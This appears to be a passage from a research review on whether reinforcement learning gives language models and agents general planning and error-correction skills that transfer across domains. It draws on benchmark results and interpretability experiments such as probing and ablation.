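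The other is that training may only make a model use a skill it already had. It may start to write out its working, for example, or give its answers in the format the test requires, which could explain some of the gain when Tajwar's team trained a model to explore. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, mention extreme cases in which models got much better at mathematics even though researchers rewarded them at random, rewarded them for wrong answers, or trained them on a single example. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something that was already there. These methods often worked well on Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but much less well on other families.

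### Giving a model 64 attempts

To tell a new skill from more reliable use of an old one, researchers can let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If it solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Averaged over a whole test, this gives a score known as pass@k. Suppose that a test has ten problems, and that before training a model solves each of them on 10% of its attempts. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four:

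| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

Before training, the model could already solve every problem if given enough attempts. Training made it reliable at six of them, which would look like a lot of learning to someone who saw only first attempts, but it could no longer solve the rest. If training had taught it something new, it would solve problems that the copy saved before training never solved in any number of attempts.

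The method can miss rare skills and count lucky guesses as successes. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 64 tries about 94% of the time. Cheng's team found that the results also depend on how much randomness researchers allow in the model's answers, and they recommend interpreting pass@k with caution.

They used it to check a claim by Yue and colleagues, who had found that reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k when k was large, and concluded that it taught models nothing fundamentally new. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as Yue's team would expect, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never caught up with its trained version. On zebra puzzles, where the player uses a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house, training raised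 pass@k at both sizes. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something new.

The models that scored 39% and 45% on zebra puzzles had trained on thousands of such puzzles, so their scores aren't evidence of transfer. Five models that other teams had trained on mathematics or science, starting from the same two Qwen models, scored between 0.1% and 1.2%. These scores are suspiciously low, because the test gives partial credit and even random guesses should earn some. Some of the five may have failed to give a complete answer in the right format.

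### Learning to play Countdown

In the number game Countdown, a player has to reach a target by combining given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A player can find it by backward chaining. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the subgoal is to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models of equal size on this game. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60%, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%.

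To find out why, the researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' written reasoning: subgoal setting, backward chaining, verification (checking an intermediate result) and backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working). The last two correspond closely to noticing errors and replanning. Before any training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama rarely did either at any stage.

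Gandhi's team then had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions to Countdown problems that displayed particular behaviours, and briefly trained Llama to imitate them before reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless text left it at 30% to 35%, so the improvement didn't come from learning to write more.

Surprisingly, Llama learned just as well from rewards after imitating examples that showed all four behaviours but reached wrong answers as it did after imitating correct ones. So it must have picked up a way of working from the examples, and the rewards then taught it to get the right answer.

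Most of this evidence has little bearing on transfer, because the examples, the training and the test were all Countdown. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers first trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, chosen and rewritten to be rich in the four behaviours. After the usual training on Countdown, it matched Qwen. When the same amount of mathematical text contained few of the behaviours, Llama improved much less. Llama therefore learned one task better after picking up habits from another, which is roughly what the learning-speed test measures. Both tasks involve arithmetic, so this is fairly near transfer.

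Gandhi and colleagues believe that the principle will extend to other domains, but they leave open which behaviours would help in programming, games or creative writing, and the answer may well differ between them. When Llama's examples showed all four behaviours, training on Countdown strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two that look most like planning. One possible reason is that Countdown is small. There are at most 7,680 ways to write an expression that uses four numbers once each (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), and many of them are equivalent. A player who keeps trying and checking expressions has a fair chance of finding a solution without working back from the target. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns rewards in the training domain, even if a different habit would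 be more useful elsewhere.

### Do the labels pick out the same skill?

A language model identified the four behaviours by reading text, so "backtracking" and the other labels describe what pieces of text have in common. A model's text can stop fitting a label while the model still does something similar. Early in training, Qwen would write that a result was too high. Later, it tried one expression after another without comment until it found the answer. It must still have been comparing its results with the target in some way, but a reader looking for explicit checks would miss this.

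The same label can also cover very different behaviour. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model compare the written working of 12 reasoning models and devise its own categories. These categories gave 11.7% higher accuracy than the fixed list from Gandhi's study in telling a large Qwen model's working from that of smaller versions. On science questions, the large model more reliably checked whether its approach suited the problem, while some of the smaller ones changed hypotheses so often that their reasoning became confused. Both behaviours could count as backtracking, though only the large model's checking is worth copying.

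In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to generalise from Countdown. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and examined the mathematics and science problems it could solve only after training. Verification, backtracking and backward chaining contributed very little to these successes. This doesn't contradict Gandhi's results, since a habit can help a model learn without explaining which problems it can solve at the end. Hard mathematics also requires knowledge that Countdown doesn't, and checking one's work can't replace that knowledge. Even the best of the trained models failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions.

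### From mathematics to planning

Mathematics is a popular subject for reinforcement learning because a program can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics also helps in other domains. They examined more than 20 models that were good at mathematics, and most had not carried their gains over. The gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

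The team then ran a controlled experiment. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 47,000 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning for one copy and imitation of a larger model's solutions for another. The table gives some of the scores:

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
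| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the planning score from 10.7% to 65.4%, but imitation raised it just as much. A third copy of the model, trained to imitate solutions that the larger model had written without thinking at length first, scored 69.3% on the planning test, even though its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%. If better mathematics had caused better planning, this copy should have gained far less in planning than the others. More likely, the original model could already answer many of the planning questions but usually failed to give a usable answer, and almost any practice at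 answering questions would have fixed this.

Huan's team measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. A score that doubles counts as a gain of 100%, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. The copy trained by reinforcement learning has a transfer figure of about 80%, but this would fall to about 15% without the planning test, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the gain outside mathematics.

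The gains in science and programming are smaller but more convincing, because the original model already did reasonably well on those tests, though they could still come from better use of existing skills. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words very little. In one mathematics problem, only 15 of the tokens it wrote were ranked differently by the original model, compared with 390 for the copy trained by imitation. With so few changes, the model probably did not learn a whole new way of thinking, although a few well-placed words such as "but" can change the direction of an argument.

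### Subjects that need their own training

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out skills from pretraining, its benefits should transfer most easily to subjects common in the pretraining data. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern with Guru, their collection of training problems from six domains. They trained Qwen models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six.

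Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains. They improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it) unless they were trained on those domains. The results were similar for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues think the domains differed because the pretraining data contained much more mathematics, programming and science, but they did not measure how much of each subject it contained.

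Test difficulty may also be part of the explanation. Even within mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped more with the easy tests than with the hard ones, and it made almost no difference to the hardest tests, which were in logic and simulation. On an easy test, a model can gain a lot just by being more careful. The study may slightly overstate transfer, because the researchers tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average across all the domains.

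Training on harder problems did not transfer better overall. A model trained on harder mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME than one trained on a mixture, but 9.2 points lower on an easy programming test and 3 points lower on one of the tests about tables. It scored 3.5 points higher on another, harder test about tables. These results weigh against the expectation that a planner that has mastered difficult problems will also find easy ones in other domains easier.

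### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Most of these tests only require a model to answer a question. An agent has to act over many turns, see what happens and adjust, so the five components are much more useful to it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in the other four. Two of the five were WebShop and ALFWorld, the online shop and household simulation that Sinha's team had studied. The others were SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items from the game Minecraft; and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a simple grid world.

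The table gives the scores of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The scores in bold are for the environment it trained in:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
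| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

On average, training raised the agent's score by 41 points in the environment it was trained in and by 3.4 points in the others. Skills transferred very well within a single environment. For example, training an agent only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Scores rose in 15 of the 20 unfamiliar cases, but about 60% of the total gain was in BabyAI. The average gain in the other four environments was only 1.7 points. The original model was already good at BabyAI, which also lists the available actions at every step, so an agent could improve there just by choosing more carefully.

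The largest gain, from SearchQA to WebShop, may have come from learning to search better. The untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search box. After practice with a search engine, it searched for the important details and was better at finding them in long pages of results. These information-gathering skills are useful in any environment with a search box. But an agent trained in ALFWorld and tested on SearchQA kept repeating almost the same search, so practice at household chores hadn't taught it to change its approach when a search failed.

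Training in BabyAI lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to rely on BabyAI's list of available actions and did badly without one. This may be true, but the same training raised a smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Training in TextCraft also affected the two models differently. TextCraft seems like good practice for planning with subgoals, since a player often has to make one item in order to make another. Of the five training environments, it gave the larger model the biggest average gain in the other environments, 6.7 points, but it slightly lowered the smaller model's average.

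### When practice makes an agent worse elsewhere

A second study of agents found mostly losses. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments at a time. Two were ALFWorld and WebShop. The others were SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed:

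| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell, by an average of 4.4 points. (Elsewhere in the paper, the WebShop score after training in ALFWorld is 17.8, which would be an even larger fall.)

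The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their agents had different training before reinforcement learning. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first trained it on examples from the three environments other than Sokoban. When the resulting agent (top row) scored lower in one of those three after practising in another environment, it may have been forgetting what it had learned from the examples. The researchers in Xi's study gave their agent no such training. Forgetting the examples can't explain the drops in Sokoban scores, though, which were as large as many of the others.

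The similarity of two environments did not reliably predict how well skill carried over. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, but training in ALFWorld reduced the SciWorld score by 8 points, while training in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, reduced it by only 5. Training in SciWorld did the least damage overall, and ALFWorld did the most. Liu and colleagues suggest that an environment preserves other skills better if it gives the agent a lot of text to sort through and requires long plans. They acknowledge that, with only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking.

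They tested one part of the idea by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw in training, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. This usually improved its performance in other environments. For example, an agent trained in WebShop scored 25.8 in ALFWorld with the added details and 17.0 without them, compared with 21.9 before training. The agent may have learned a small piece of general skill, since judging what is relevant is useful almost anywhere. But most of the other scores remained below their starting level, so the main effect was to reduce how much performance the agent lost in other environments.

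Training in several environments may work better than training in one. Xi's team trained agents in two environments, one after the other, and found that they usually kept almost everything they had learned in the first. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft still scored 86.3 in WebShop. It scored 82.5 in TextCraft, only slightly more than the 80.9 scored by an agent trained only in TextCraft.

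All the models in these experiments are small, and most practised in only one or two environments. The largest AI companies train far larger models on many more tasks, and those models may transfer more of what they learn. Even so, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that an agent trained in one environment will act well in all of them.

### What mixed training hides

Companies rarely train a model on a single domain, because mixing domains works well. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six of their domains, it did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. But the separate experiments indicate that its gains in logic, simulation and tables came mainly from practice in those domains, so the final scores alone aren't enough to establish that it had one general reasoning skill.

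Apriel-Reasoner, a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow, is one of the better-documented examples of mixed training. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained it on public problems in mathematics, programming, logic, following instructions and calling software functions. They chose a starting model whose earlier training was well documented and included no reinforcement learning. The trained model improved on the graduate-level science test and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, although neither belonged to the five training domains. Its answers were also 30% to 50% shorter.

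This is good evidence that the training as a whole helped outside the domains it covered. It doesn't show which of the five domains helped, or whether the model became better at reasoning or just better at using what it knew about science. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the training, leaving out a different domain each time.

Outsiders usually know much less than this. Pardinas and colleagues point out that even developers who release a model's parameters often don't disclose which domains they trained it on, or in what proportions, and that Qwen's developers describe their training data only in general terms. Most of the experiments above started from Qwen models, so even those researchers couldn't be sure what their models had already practised.

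The problem is worse for the leading companies' models. When a new model does well in a domain that looks unfamiliar, outsiders usually can't test the version before reinforcement learning, and they don't know whether the training included that domain or something very like it. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the growth in METR's task lengths are therefore weak evidence of a general skill.

A company could remove much of this doubt by keeping one domain out of the reinforcement learning and publishing the model's scores in that domain before and after the training. It would also need to check how much material about that domain was in the pretraining data, and to give both versions of the model many attempts at each problem.

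## Whether trained networks reuse the same internal parts

Even a company with perfect before-and-after scores could not tell from them how its model works, because two equally good scores could come from one part of the network or from two. The model's written reasoning is also a poor guide. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps connect in 1,260 pieces of written reasoning by five models on mathematics, science and debating questions. The connections in the text did not match measurements of which steps influenced which inside the models.

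The decisive experiment would look inside the network directly. It has three steps:

1. Find an internal part that carries out one component in one domain, such as noticing errors in software.
2. Disable or strengthen that part.
3. Check whether the component changes in an unrelated domain, such as noticing errors in wedding plans.

Suppose that a model catches 60% of the errors that researchers plant in either domain. The table shows what might happen when they disable the part that notices errors in software:

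| | Software errors caught | Wedding errors caught | Score on hard tasks with no errors to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| After, if both domains use one part | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| After, if each domain has its own part | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| After, if the part does something more basic | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The last column helps rule out parts like the laptop's power cable, which every program needs but which does no planning. None of the studies below completes all three steps for any of the five components, but some come close.

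### How researchers find a part

A neural network passes numbers, called activations, between simple units called neurons. Researchers have three main ways to connect these numbers with what the network does.

A probe is a small program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's activations, such as where a game-playing network will move five turns later. If the probe works on new games, the information is in the network, though the network may not use it.

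A direction is a pattern across many activations. Suppose two neurons have average activations of 0.8 and 0.3 just before a model abandons an approach, and 0.5 and 0.2 overall. The difference, (0.3, 0.1), is a candidate direction for backtracking. Researchers can add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, to see whether the model backtracks more.

Ablation means disabling a part of the network by setting its activations to zero or replacing them with values from a different input. If performance falls, the network was probably using that part.

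### Plans for pushing boxes

The clearest evidence of planning inside a network comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and reward, without being given a planning program or an explicit model of the game.

Probes could predict from the network's activations whether it would later push a box off each square on the board, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. Giving it extra time before its first move improved the routes.

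To check that the routes controlled the network's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long way 98.8% of the time and pushed a box the long way 80.6% of the time. When they added random directions of similar size instead, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

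In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network builds its routes. The network stores routes in 59 sets of activations, or "path channels", most of which represent a single direction of movement. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box or the player should go right from there. Erasing the values these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

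This study also illustrates the weakness of probes. Changing the path channels for the player's movement redirected the player 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for changing what earlier probes had identified. Those probes had partly relied on activations that were only correlated with the plan.

The connections between path channels extend a route one square at a time from either end. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same connections spread back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can take over. In this network, backward chaining, a form of obstacle spotting and a form of replanning therefore share some internal parts. This fits the idea of a single planning skill, though only within one game.

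The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but strengthening its route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. The same connections seem unlikely to help with a hotel booking, because they represent moves between neighbouring squares. A network that also handled bookings would have to represent the bookings as something like a grid, or learn other connections.

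Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of the same design that plays a small version of Pac-Man. This suggests that the design is good at learning to plan, but a part would count as shared only if it served both games in a single network. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### One motif in several tasks

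In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks on 15 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to animals. The networks were tiny, typically with 128 or 256 units. In most of the tasks, the network receives one or two directions on a circle and has to respond with a direction. Depending on the task, it might have to point the same way or the opposite way, either immediately or from memory after the signal has gone.

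A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of activity that carries out one computation. For example, the network stores a direction when its activity settles at one of many resting points arranged in a ring, each standing for a direction. Several tasks that required this kind of memory used the same ring. The researchers showed this by gradually changing the input that specifies the task. As the input moved from one task to the other, the ring shifted smoothly and stayed intact. For tasks that needed different computations, the relevant resting point could jump elsewhere.

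They also disabled clusters of units. Disabling the cluster for delayed responses impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. Disabling other clusters had similarly selective effects.

The most useful experiment tested how quickly networks learned a new task, which was to remember a direction and then point the opposite way. The researchers first trained some networks on two other tasks, one that involved pointing the opposite way and one that involved remembering. These networks then learned the new task about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks, even though training on it could change only the input that identifies the task. Networks that had never been trained to point the opposite way learned slowly, and those with no earlier training learned slowly or not at all.

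So one study found a shared mechanism and also showed that sharing it speeds up learning, which the recordings from monkeys judging colours and shapes could not show. Networks nearly ten times larger shared motifs too, so sharing isn't just a way to save space. But even among these 15 tasks, three relied on motifs of their own, and networks learned two of those three less well by this method than by ordinary training.

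All 15 tasks use the same inputs and outputs, so reusing parts across them is very near transfer, and none of them requires a plan. Motifs for setting subgoals or replanning, if they exist, may be equally reusable, but finding a ring that stores directions gives little reason to expect such motifs.

### Separate neurons for separate subjects

A study of a much wider range of tasks had a less encouraging result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined six language models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains: language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

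For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying two numbers: how much its activation differed between the two problems, and how sensitive the model's answer was to that neuron. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for a task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured how accuracy changed on every other task:

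| Source of the disabled neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

This is the kind of experiment that could settle the question, and the result is evidence against a single set of neurons that does all reasoning. Arithmetic and code share some neurons, so sharing extends beyond a single type of problem. Two tasks from different domains shared 3.0% of their top neurons, compared with 12.9% for tasks from the same domain. Two random selections of that size would share about 0.1% at most. Some of the shared neurons may just help a model output an answer, whatever the question.

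The experiment provides less evidence about planning, because its tasks require a short answer straight away. A model doesn't have to set subgoals, notice a failed step or decide what to find out.

The scoring method could also miss a general planner. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 for 86 + 15 and 0.4 for 86 + 16, and its sensitivity is 2. Its score is (0.9 − 0.4) × 2 = 1. A neuron that helped the model keep to the task might have an activation of 0.9 for both problems, so its score would be zero however important it was. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set activations to zero or to their average, but both tests disabled neurons that this method had picked. Their results are therefore much better evidence that domains have specialised parts than that they have no part in common.

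AlKhamissi and colleagues looked in language models for a counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network. They used the neuroscientists' method of comparing activity in two conditions, much as Fedorenko's team had compared sentences with made-up words. According to Han's team, disabling the language units found this way impaired language tasks, but the results for reasoning were mixed. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) also calls the reasoning results preliminary. It compares the damage from disabling such units with the damage from disabling random units and the least active ones, which is a useful check because removing almost any large group of units might do some harm. For now, there is no good evidence that language models have a multiple-demand network.

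### Choosing the last word first

Language models plan a little, at least when they write verse. A model could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line, or choose one early and write toward it.

Researchers test this by changing the activations for a future word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies internal features that promote particular words, including one for "night" in a couplet that ends with that word. Strengthening a feature for "dream" in other text often led to phrases such as "recurring dream", where the earlier word leads into the later one. Larger models were easier to steer.

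*What's the plan?* (2026) applies similar methods to rhymes and questions. In one test across 23 models, researchers tried to steer a model toward an answer such as "heart" and checked whether it also wrote "a" rather than "an" beforehand. The study reports evidence that models adjust the earlier word. This is a small example of backward chaining, because the answer determines which article must come before it.

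Finding the same pattern in rhymes and in answers to questions is evidence that one description fits both. The study computed a separate direction for each answer, so the direction for "heart" identifies the model's target, not the part of the model that makes earlier words fit it. To test decisively whether both tasks use the same part, researchers would have to find that part, disable it in couplets, and check whether "a heart" becomes "an heart".

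Explanations of large language models are also often narrow. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues' (2025) explanations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku apply only to the prompts they studied.

### Where backtracking comes from

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that makes it backtrack. They used a small reasoning model that its developers had trained from Llama-3.1-8B. The best direction came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, so it did not simply reflect backtracking that had already happened. Adding the direction made the model write "Wait" and "Hmm" more often.

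Ward's team then fed the same written reasoning to the original Llama and calculated a direction from its activations. This direction worked about as well as the first at making the reasoning model backtrack, but neither made the original Llama backtrack. The signal apparently existed before the reasoning training, which then connected it to backtracking. This fits the evidence that such training often brings out what a model already has.

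The direction predicts backtracking poorly. It was often present when the model did not backtrack, and sometimes absent when it did. The team suspects that it is one of several signals that work together. Even random noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. Counting such words also can't show whether a model is catching real mistakes or has just become hesitant.

The direction came from prompts in ten categories combined, so it can't show whether backtracking in one category depends on the same signal as backtracking in another. A simple test would be to calculate the direction from one category and test it in the other nine.

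Some models reason through internal activations without writing their steps down, so studying them doesn't require counting words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks which answer such a model favours as it works on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher when the model switched, though questions that prompt a switch may differ from the rest in other ways.

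*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) is the closest of these studies to a test of error correction across domains. It uses one model's internal representations to correct another model's answers. The correction rate averaged about 25% both for short factual questions and for school mathematics, but the models that were easiest to correct in one domain were the hardest to correct in the other. The same method therefore worked in both domains, but what it acted on inside the models seems to have depended on the domain.

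### An experiment within reach

Researchers could attempt the decisive experiment for error correction with existing tools. Ward's team found a direction for backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that Tsui trained to recheck its work. The rechecking carried over to mathematics even though most of the training examples were unrelated to it, which gives some reason to suspect a shared internal part.

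Researchers could plant errors in two kinds of text with little in common, such as wrong answers in sums and seating plans that put one guest at two tables. They would calculate a direction from the sums alone, remove it, and count how many seating errors the trained model still corrected. They would also need to remove random directions of the same size and test the model on seating plans without errors.

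If the model corrected far fewer seating errors and otherwise worked normally, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If it corrected as many as before, the result would be harder to interpret, because several signals may trigger backtracking and the researchers might have removed only one. To test whether the shared part also helps with learning, they could use Driscoll's method and train the model in a third domain, once with the part intact and once without it.
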